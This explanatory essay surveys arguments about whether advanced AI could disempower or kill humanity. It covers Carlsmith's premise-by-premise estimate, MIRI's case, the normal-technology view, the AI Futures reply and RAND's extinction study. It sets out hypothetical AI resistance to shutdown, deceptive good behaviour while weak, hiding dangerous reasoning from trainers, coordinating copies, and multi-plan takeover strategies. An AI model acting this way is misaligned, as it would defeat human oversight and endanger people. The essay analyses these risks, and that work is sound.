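If the system were certain to block the shutdown, its chance of reaching the goal would be 90%. If the attempt fails with probability *f*, and failure always leads to shutdown, the chance is 90% − 85% × *f*, which is higher than 73% only if *f* is below 20%. A weak system that would probably get caught therefore does better by cooperating, even if it has the same goal as a strong system that does better by resisting. This makes the weak system's good behaviour poor evidence of how the strong one would behave.

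The calculation assumes that the AI plans ahead and has a goal that depends on what happens after the possible shutdown. A system that aims only to give a good answer within the next minute would gain little from controlling a power station. Carlsmith therefore limits his claim to agents that plan in suitable ways and understand how power would help them. He also allows that developers might remove the worst tendencies, such as a willingness to harm people directly, from a system that still seeks power in other ways. MIRI replies that companies want AI for long and difficult projects, and that finishing such projects requires persistence in getting round obstacles. MIRI seems right about the commercial demand, but persistence in a task doesn't have to include resistance to being told to stop. A human engineer can be very persistent about finishing a bridge and still stop when the client cancels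 it.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. This counts against the hope some people have that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is right and want to do it. For example, improving a program built to lose at chess makes it better at losing and doesn't change its goal to winning. But Carlsmith notes that the thesis covers only what is possible in principle, so the systems people actually build could still tend towards certain goals, good or bad.

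### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Anyone who knows how Stockfish, the top chess program, compares with the human world champion can predict that Stockfish would win, but almost nobody can predict its twentieth move. A person who could reliably predict its moves could play them herself and be as strong as Stockfish.

Chess ratings turn this into arithmetic. A player rated *D* points above her opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a point, of

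1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A gap of 400 points gives about 91%, and a gap of 800 gives about 99%. The formula contains no information about any move.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. In a talk that MIRI quotes, Stuart Russell calls the world "a larger chess board", on which machines may one day look further ahead than people. MIRI also argues that not knowing how events will unfold doesn't make the odds even, just as a lottery ticket will either win or lose but doesn't have a 50% chance of winning. In its view, most of the goals an AI could have, and most of the states of the world it could pursue, would leave no room for human life.

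The lottery comparison assumes that training picks a goal more or less at random from all possible goals. But a process can reliably produce a rare result, as builders do when they make houses, even though most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses. The outcome depends on how well training narrows the choice, so the lottery argument relies on the earlier claim about training and adds little support of its own.

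The chess analogy has problems too. Chess ratings predict results because they summarise thousands of games, but there are no past contests between humanity and a superintelligence to base a prediction on. Chess also gives both sides equal pieces. A beginner with enough extra pieces will beat anyone, and people would begin this contest owning the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. The rules of chess also guarantee that the players have opposite goals, so the analogy can at most show who would win a conflict, and whether there would be one depends on the arguments about aims.

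Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* objects that, unlike chess, battles, elections and other large social events may be too complex for anyone to predict or control, however clever they are. MIRI argues that this complexity would instead help a superintelligence, because more options mean more ways to attack that the defenders haven't thought of. It adds that a superintelligence could attempt many takeover plans and would need only one to work.

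The benefit of having many plans depends on what happens when one fails. Suppose an AI has 20 independent plans, each with a 10% chance of success. If failures have no consequences, the chance that at least one plan works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. But if the AI tries them one at a time, and each failure carries a 30% risk that people discover the plot and stop the AI for good, the chance falls to about 27%. The AI could avoid this by launching all 20 at once, but it would then have to prepare them all without anyone noticing any of them.

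Greater intelligence also doesn't guarantee control. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He warns against confusing "better than human" with "arbitrarily capable", and adds that by the time a superintelligent AI exists, people may have trustworthy AI systems on their side and better security than they have now.

MIRI has in mind a very large gap between AI and humans. It asks readers to imagine, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think at 10,000 times human speed and never stop. They would do about 190 years' worth of thinking each week, and would beat humanity for the same reason a modern army would beat an 11th-century one. MIRI admits that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to simulate a great deal and test very little, as designers of space probes do. With a gap that large,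 the chess analogy seems fairly good despite the differences. With a smaller gap, such as between a good general and a mediocre one, luck and the size of the armies would matter much more.

### What wide deployment adds

MIRI observes that people build AI to have large effects on the world, so they give it the access it needs to have them. An AI buried underground without a network connection could do no harm, but nobody would pay for it. A misaligned system in wide use might therefore not have to break into anything. Carlsmith adds that an AI could take over automated factories, laboratories, weapons and power grids more easily than ones that need human workers, and that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time such systems exist.

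Running many copies of a system makes its rare failures common. Suppose a system seeks power only in an unusual situation that comes up once in ten million tasks. One copy doing 1,000 tasks a day would encounter it about once in 27 years, while a million copies would together encounter it 100 times a day. Testers could easily miss such a fault before release. Carlsmith also expects that copies of one system might coordinate much better than groups of people do. In an extreme case, there could be so many back-ups that deleting them all would require shutting down the internet or destroying existing computers.

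Dependence on AI makes it harder to act on a warning. A government might come to think there is a 5% chance that the AI running its hospitals and payments is misaligned. Switching it off would certainly do harm that day, to prevent a harm that probably wouldn't happen. Officials would be tempted to wait for better evidence, which a capable misaligned AI would try to hide. MIRI expects the harm from a shutdown to grow as AI becomes more entangled with the economy. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, therefore want governments to build an "off switch" in advance: the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand.

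Wide deployment may also make people safer, because a system used in millions of workplaces has far more chances to misbehave where someone will see it than one used only inside a single company. If an unreleased system improved itself as Coxon fears, it might still gain access and copy itself on its own.

### Carlsmith's calculation

In his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith divides the argument for the danger into six premises. He estimates the probability that each will hold by 2070, assuming the earlier premises are true. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

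| Premise | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
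| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two premises at 40% lower the total most. Carlsmith is unsure how hard it will be to build systems that behave well in the conditions they actually meet, which is easier than making them behave well in all conditions. He also sees a very big difference between $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the end of human control. The total of about 5% covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

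In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small increases in the individual probabilities are enough to produce a change this large, because the estimate multiplies them together. If the first five each rise by about 15% of their value, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product doubles to about 10%. When he used low and high values he could take seriously, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

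Multiplying the probabilities also shows how much confidence the stronger claims require. Someone who thinks each of six premises is 90% likely should give the conclusion only about 53%, because 0.9^6 ≈ 0.53. To reach 90% this way, the premises would have to average about 98%. MIRI's research leadership puts extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively soon. In an interview that Business Today reported in 2026, Soares put the chance "that we don't have a decade" at "more than 50%". Either MIRI's leaders are nearly certain of every step, or they think many routes lead to extinction, so one failed step hardly matters. MIRI's lottery comparison suggests the second. According to Lawfare's review of the book, by contrast, the thesis rests on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

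### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky calls the suspected error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", and Carlsmith accepts that his method could go wrong in this way. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% in the morning and 30% in the afternoon. A wet morning usually means that a weather front has arrived, so the chance of a wet afternoon after a wet morning may be 70%. The chance of rain in both is then 21%, not the 9% that comes from multiplying 30% by 30%. When people estimate a long series of steps, they often don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. If a misaligned AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, for example, many reassuring assumptions about regulators and engineers have turned out to be false.

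The number of premises can also distort the answer. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can reach at most 53% with six premises and 28% with twelve, even if the twelve describe the same events in more detail. A catastrophe can also happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith therefore regards the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two.

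He also tried the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since he already knew the first answer and tried to keep his numbers consistent. His better reply is that using fewer premises can also mislead, because a single estimate for "AI takes over" hides the separate things that would have to go wrong first, and a vivid story can make them feel like one event.

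Other biases may push Carlsmith's estimate up. He says that the people he talks to most about the subject, including friends and colleagues, are heavily selected for being worried about it. He also has a general sense that detailed visions of the future tend to be wrong. The objection that multiplying the premises' probabilities lowers the answer is therefore a fair warning, but it doesn't justify any particular higher number. Someone who thinks 5% is too low still has to explain which premise deserves a higher probability and why.

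### Would AI improve itself fast enough?

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks a different part of the case. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's original argument relied on the singularity hypothesis, which says that AI will improve its own intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons for doubt:

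- Growth this extreme is implausible to begin with, so believing in it requires unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, $1 billion of research in today's terms led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one.
- One slow component can hold back the rest. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole is only ten times faster.
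- Energy, capital and the laws of physics set limits. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Exponential growth in computing power has tended to bring only linear gains in performance, for example in chess, Go and weather prediction.

He also recalls a well-known 1960 model of world population, which fitted the past well and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

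People who expect rapid growth often accept that ideas get harder to find, but they question whether research gets harder faster than the researchers improve. Suppose that an AI's ability first doubles in a year, and that each doubling lets it do twice as much research per month. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third just under 7, so growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If each requires 2.5 times as much, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so growth slows. The outcome therefore depends on the ratio between the two rates, which will have to be measured in AI-driven research. Even if growth accelerated, bottlenecks and physical limits would eventually stop it, though perhaps not before AI had far surpassed people.

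*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to sceptics by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. This seems a good, if limited, answer, since an AI doesn't have to be a thousand times more intelligent than people to be dangerous, and Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on very fast growth in his argument.

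But slower growth weakens the case that the AI would win. Thorstad points out that it gives competitors time to catch up and people time to react, so it becomes harder to show that one system could dominate the world. Carlsmith relies on more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money and influencing people, and Thorstad thinks it would take a much more detailed argument to show that these could destroy humanity. A similar dispute arose in the LessWrong comments on MIRI's essay *The problem*. Someone offered to soften a passage to say that people usually cease to be able to compete within "a handful of years" after AI becomes competitive at a task. A critic answered that this would substantially complicate the argument for AI takeover. It would, because during those years people would have AI roughly as capable as themselves, which they could study, regulate and use to guard against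 its successors.

### Could people correct the aims by trial and error?

Engineers rarely get anything right the first time, so they build, watch what fails and fix it. AI companies have improved their products in the same way, and Carlsmith thinks this could well be enough to avert catastrophe. He expects warning shots, in which AI systems steal money or manipulate people on a scale that does real but containable harm. These could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. People have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to use less nuclear power, and people have mostly refused to clone human beings.

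MIRI answers that trial and error only works if people survive the errors. Developers can test a system repeatedly while it has no real chance of taking over, but they find out whether those tests predicted its behavior only when it first has that chance. If the tests were wrong, there may be no second attempt. A low-stakes test won't show whether a system would abuse real power if the system knows it is being watched. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this kind of awareness as a precondition for the danger, meaning that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

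The shutdown calculation is a numerical example of the same point. The system behaves well as long as its chance of failure is above 20%, so it passes every test it takes while it is weak. But this example assumes that the AI judges its own chances correctly. A system that misjudges them will sometimes try to resist when it can't succeed, and its developers will catch it. MIRI itself says the first AI systems to attempt deception are relatively bad at it. But it fears observers will take this incompetence as a sign that there is nothing to worry about, and that training a system to stop showing dangerous thoughts may only teach it to hide them.

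Competition could also keep companies from adopting safer systems after an accident. Carlsmith describes an "alignment tax", the extra cost or lost performance that comes with a safer system. If the tax is 2%, most companies would probably accept it after a frightening accident. If it is 50%, a careful company would fall behind a careless one, and so would anyone trying to use safe AI systems to restrain unsafe ones. Very rapid progress would make this worse by leaving less time between an accident and the next, more capable system.

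Trial and error is therefore most promising if capability rises gradually and clumsy deception comes well before skilful deception. Developers would then have a period in which their systems could attempt deception but not yet avoid detection. While mistakes would still do little harm, they could test whether retraining a system they have caught makes it honest or only more careful.

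## The case that AI can spread without threatening human survival

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to make AI safer by trial and error, as they have with earlier technologies, because they think its effects will arrive slowly enough. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which they consider normal even though both transformed society. They accept that AI's capabilities may increase indefinitely, but argue that people can keep control of it without drastic new policies or a technical breakthrough.

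They offer this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Extinction would be an extreme outcome, so a reader could accept their median and still think there was a 5% chance of everyone dying. To lower that estimate, they would have to show why the dangerous routes are blocked, as well as why the ordinary route is the most likely.

### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things often lumped together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, while diffusion may also require firms, habits and laws to change. A new model can reach hundreds of millions of phones almost at once, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to test a product built on it, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

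AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Narayanan, Kapoor and others listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend or which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more complex system, a sepsis-detection tool from the health-records company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had diagnosed.

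Learning from experience is also slow when the experience is risky. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, as better driving allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because developers could expand each round only as far as safety allowed. In ordinary office work, the obstacle is often that nobody has written down how the job is done, so each organisation has to find out separately what AI can do for it.

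Electrification is their main precedent. The economic historian Paul David found that for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for measured productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a central shaft, and the machines were lined up along it. *Big tech transitions are slow*, from Roots of Progress, explains that replacing the engine with a large electric motor wasn't enough. The gains came once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines to suit the flow of materials. That meant redesigning the factory and hiring and training workers differently. The economist Brad DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, puts the delay at nearly half a century from the invention of the dynamo. A 2025 article in the IMF's magazine applies the same lesson to AI, whose contribution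 to productivity it calls modest so far.

The precedent of electrification is good evidence that a technology can exist for decades before it changes how most people work, but weaker evidence about how long AI will take. Electrification required generating stations, cables and motors, while AI reaches people through networks and devices they already have. AI can also help a firm plan its own reorganisation, which electric motors could not do. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the broad automation of human work that Narayanan himself expects would be nothing like the arrival of the internet.

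A slow change isn't necessarily a safe one either. The displacement scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* could take decades and still end badly.

### Power, control and resilience

The argument about safety is largely separate from the one about economics. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its risks justify extraordinary government action.

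Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. An AI's power would likewise depend on what it had access to. A system that understood banking better than any banker couldn't move a customer's money without access to the account. MIRI worries mainly about an AI's aims because it expects a sufficiently capable system to get whatever access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stop capability from turning into power, so they are much less worried about aims.

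Persuasion matters to Narayanan and Kapoor's case because a capable system might talk someone into giving it access. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that donations are a poor test, since people often give money away willingly. Their prediction therefore still stands as worded, but the idea they based it on, that trained people are already close to the limit of what is possible, now looks doubtful.

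Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without first solving alignment. For example, a company that uses AI to pay its bills could allow payments only to approved suppliers, cap each one at $5,000, delay them for a day so that staff can cancel them, and have a simpler program freeze the account if spending jumps. None of these measures depends on the AI's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that would lose much of the benefit of automation and the person might start approving actions without checking them. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it has done it.

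Narayanan and Kapoor think a paper-clip maximiser would never be given control of a factory, because organisations give a system more responsibility only after it has done well with less. A robot that stole paper clips or ignored traffic laws because someone told it to fetch them as quickly as possible would be out of service the same day. This safeguard works against a system that is clumsy or too literal, but less well against one that behaves until it has enough power to stop behaving, as in the shutdown calculation above. Narayanan and Kapoor call that kind of deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. The essay gives reasons for hope more than evidence that these methods will keep up with more capable systems, so that question remains open.

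Commercial pressure promotes safety in some industries. Waymo, the self-driving car company with the strongest reputation for safety, overtook Cruise, which expanded more aggressively and lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this didn't happen with social media, because harms were hard to trace to a particular product. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. That is a large omission in an argument about survival, since armed forces have the most destructive weapons and a strong motive to let machines use them.

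To deal with misuse, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, favours resilience over limits on who may build or obtain powerful AI. Resilience here means the capacity to absorb harm and recover. It calls such limits brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. The essay, which also appeared in the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter, concedes that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because a criminal can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to change. Its model is computer security, where programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and defenders benefited because they could run these programs on their own systems first. Against biological attacks, it wants laboratories that make genetic material to screen their orders, and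 governments to track dangerous supplies.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner agrees that restriction can't last, since a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a good laptop a couple of years later. She adds that this doesn't solve the problem, and wants defenders to use those years to prepare. Resilience seems a sensible answer to any attack people can recover from, but it offers less against extinction, which would have to be prevented. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that some resilience measures, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever existed.

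### What the adoption figures measure

People use adoption figures to argue both that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology and that it is barely changing the economy. Both claims can be true because the figures count different things.

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one person in seven worldwide, but that count treats someone who asks for a recipe once a week the same as someone who works with it all day. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor reported a similar gap in a 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. The share rose sharply when OpenAI began selecting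 the model automatically, so at least that delay had a simple technical fix.

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026. If the share kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years. If it kept growing by the same proportion, it would take under three. Either pace would be much faster than electrification. But a firm that drafts a few emails with AI counts the same on this question as one that has rebuilt its whole business around it.

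McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. So large firms are giving AI more work without more of them seeing a return, as one would expect if the hard part is reorganising. The survey relies on self-reporting, though, and returns could lag behind spending by a year or two.

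Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan in September 2026. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The whole job then takes about 77% as long, so a team can release 30% more. Even if writing code took no time, the team could release only 56% more, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. The real split may be different, but this is the kind of limit Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, and it lasts only as long as AI can't do the rest of the work.

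Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement.

The fastest change is inside the AI companies. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the figures rely on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" the same month, but *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, from Help Net Security, reported that the intern had needed human help on more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

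The figures support slow diffusion in profits and the reorganisation of work, but not in access, which has spread extremely fast. They support it least in AI research, where rapid change would matter most for the superintelligence scenario.

### The reply from AI Futures

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the most detailed response to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes six of their claims. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to progress much faster than they do, and is by several people who worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass people.

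**Advanced AI will spread slowly.** The reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, such as hospital administrators, but the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. In one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in another the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people didn't wait for their institutions. Another of the reply's examples is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. X took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions after it returned.

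Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that such surveys mix trivial uses with serious ones. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024, and doctors who ask for a second opinion still make the decision themselves. AI Futures seems to be right that individuals take up AI quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right that those individuals have handed over little authority to it.

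However, AI Futures has a better argument, which is that only three adopters matter much: the AI companies, the government and the military. The scenario Coxon fears requires adoption only by the AI companies. In the government survey the reply cites, 51% of employees already used AI at least several times a week, and the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Slow adoption elsewhere would do little to prevent a disaster that began in one of these places.

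**The outside world limits the speed of progress.** AI Futures points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive needn't take two decades. Suppose a driving system needs 10 million miles of experience, and its developer's test cars cover 10,000 miles a day. Learning will take 1,000 days, or 100 if the system learns ten times as much from each mile. One reader replied that teenagers may be drawing on abilities from evolution, which an AI would have to learn from scratch.

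Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are largely external, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, however capable the researchers are. The argument is convincing for medicine and much of the economy, but less so for writing and testing software, where an AI can get the experience it needs on a computer.

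**Some argue that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.** AI Futures replies that "more intelligent" is a usable idea, just as a jumbo jet is larger than a person even though size can mean height, weight or volume. Alexander gave Pinker a similar answer. AI Futures also sees no reason why the best people today should be at the limit of ability in any field.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people's abilities include their tools, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. Better AI then improves both sides. But they concede that in chess a person with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves, so the person adds little beyond the formal right to decide. Their argument depends heavily on how many important fields resemble chess, and they expect few will.

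**Control is enough without alignment.** AI Futures agrees that control is valuable while AI is near the human level, and in its own scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But it compares relying on control permanently to using a strong password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. A strong password keeps out ordinary criminals, though an agency with a state's resources will find another way in. For the same reason, the CIA checks its employees' loyalty as well as securing its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that people should never let an AI system acquire a state's resources, which works if people notice in time that a system is acquiring them.

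Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true danger may be zero and research could show this. They compare catastrophic misalignment to asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. They consider nuclear war different, because its probability reflects events that haven't happened yet. AI Futures answers that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and that in early 2020 many people dismissed the possibility of a COVID-19 pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. AI Futures seems right that being unsure whether a danger exists is a poor reason to act as though it doesn't, but Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on such risks, and object mainly to basing drastic policies on probabilities they consider too unreliable.

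**There is no need to plan for what comes after.** Narayanan and Kapoor compare looking further ahead to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. AI Futures guesses that they mean a delay of 50 to 100 years, and notes that people now regret how long earlier generations put off dealing with climate change and antibiotic resistance.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they thought the reply mostly didn't address their argument. For example, they said they had barely discussed self-improving AI because they don't expect it to overcome the external obstacles. In a footnote, they added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

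### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 both camps published a joint essay in Asterisk Magazine, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI.

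They agree that AI will be a normal technology until it gets close to that point. When AI automates one task, people will probably be able to move to another, and the tasks it can't yet do will hold back the rest. They also agree that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all, because the machines would also learn the new tasks better than people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

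The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether strong AGI could come soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory can produce it by making language models larger. They expect it to require long experience of the real world, and think people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The three *AI 2027* contributors who joined the essay gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. They expect most methods of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they think alignment has to be solved by then.

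This agreement makes the 2026 adoption figures much less useful for deciding between the two views. Suppose someone considers both views equally likely, and thinks flat profits in 2026 had a 90% chance if Narayanan and Kapoor were right and an 80% chance if *AI 2027* was. Seeing flat profits should raise her confidence in Narayanan and Kapoor's view from 50% to only about 53%. Record benchmark scores are also weak evidence against their view, since both camps thought AI could match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.

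Some of the joint essay's predictions already look too cautious about what AI can do. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that before strong AGI, AI wouldn't be able to operate on its own for long periods. By May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and others were reporting in the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter mounting evidence that agents could work almost unaided for very long periods on certain kinds of task. Kapoor and colleagues also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The manuscripts don't refute the prediction, because the company warned that the rest could contain errors and because mathematics needs no laboratory, but they do suggest that it was bold to extend the prediction to 2029.

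The two camps are even closer on policy. Both say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems must not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Both want companies to be open about their safety measures and think a secret burst of AI self-improvement inside a company could be catastrophic. So the normal-technology position, at least as Narayanan and Kapoor now hold it, depends on people keeping AI away from critical systems, and they don't predict that AI would be harmless otherwise.

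### Other reasons for reassurance

Yann LeCun, who has said he has no concerns about extinction, also doubts that today's methods will lead to human-level AI. Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he calls large language models "not a viable path" to it. If he is right, AGI may be a long way off. But his doubt is about how AGI could be built, so it gives no reason to think AGI would be safe if researchers did build it, whether from language models or by another method.

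Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that AI research may be stuck on popular ideas. They cite a study of 241 academic subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers publish a great many papers and have worked mainly with one design, the transformer, for most of the past decade. This is also a reason to expect AGI later, but it would not make AGI any safer once it arrived.

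Companies could still have some commercial incentive to make AI safe after AGI is developed, because they would lose customers if their systems caused visible harm. But this incentive works only when people can see the harm and trace it to its source, and a very capable misaligned system would have reasons to hide both.

Power would still depend on access after AGI arrived, since even a brilliant system needs electricity, money and machines. But that would reassure people only if they had denied the system access to them. This would be hard if millions of copies were already running factories and ministries, and easier if people had followed the joint essay's advice.

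### What would count against the position

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because it concerns what happens after a capability exists. This reasoning is consistent, but it rules out much of the evidence people usually argue about. They also think that if they are wrong, they are likely to be completely wrong.

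By its authors' account, the position would be refuted if strong AGI were in use by about 2035. An earlier sign against it would be AI research that kept accelerating after people stopped contributing, particularly if the resulting systems could do unfamiliar jobs outside the laboratory without long practice. Another would be the adoption of AI in safety-critical work without the usual delay, for example if hospitals or air traffic controllers handed decisions to a new model within months of its release and had no practical way to take them back.

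The safety argument could fail even if the economy changed slowly. The clearest evidence against it would be an AI system that obtained money, computers or authority that its operators had deliberately withheld, and kept them after the operators tried to shut it down.

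## Whether powerful AI could kill everyone, and whether it would

An AI system that kept money, computers and authority against its operators' wishes would be dangerous, but killing everyone would require much more. The system would need a way to reach people on remote islands and in mountain villages as well as in cities. It would also need a reason to kill them, or at least no reason to avoid killing them as a side effect of something else.

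### What RAND looked for

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at the RAND Corporation in May 2025, is the most direct study of how AI could kill everyone. The team tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer explains that people seemed to his team too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might have. The team counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

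The team examined how AI might exploit nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. This method is better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. One convincing scenario would show that AI could cause extinction, but finding all three unconvincing would provide little evidence about scenarios the team didn't examine.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them, about one for every 12,000 square kilometres of land. Vermeer expects that even if an AI launched all of them, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Edward Geist, also of RAND, takes a similar view of today's weapons in The Debrief, but he thinks a country could build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it really wanted to.

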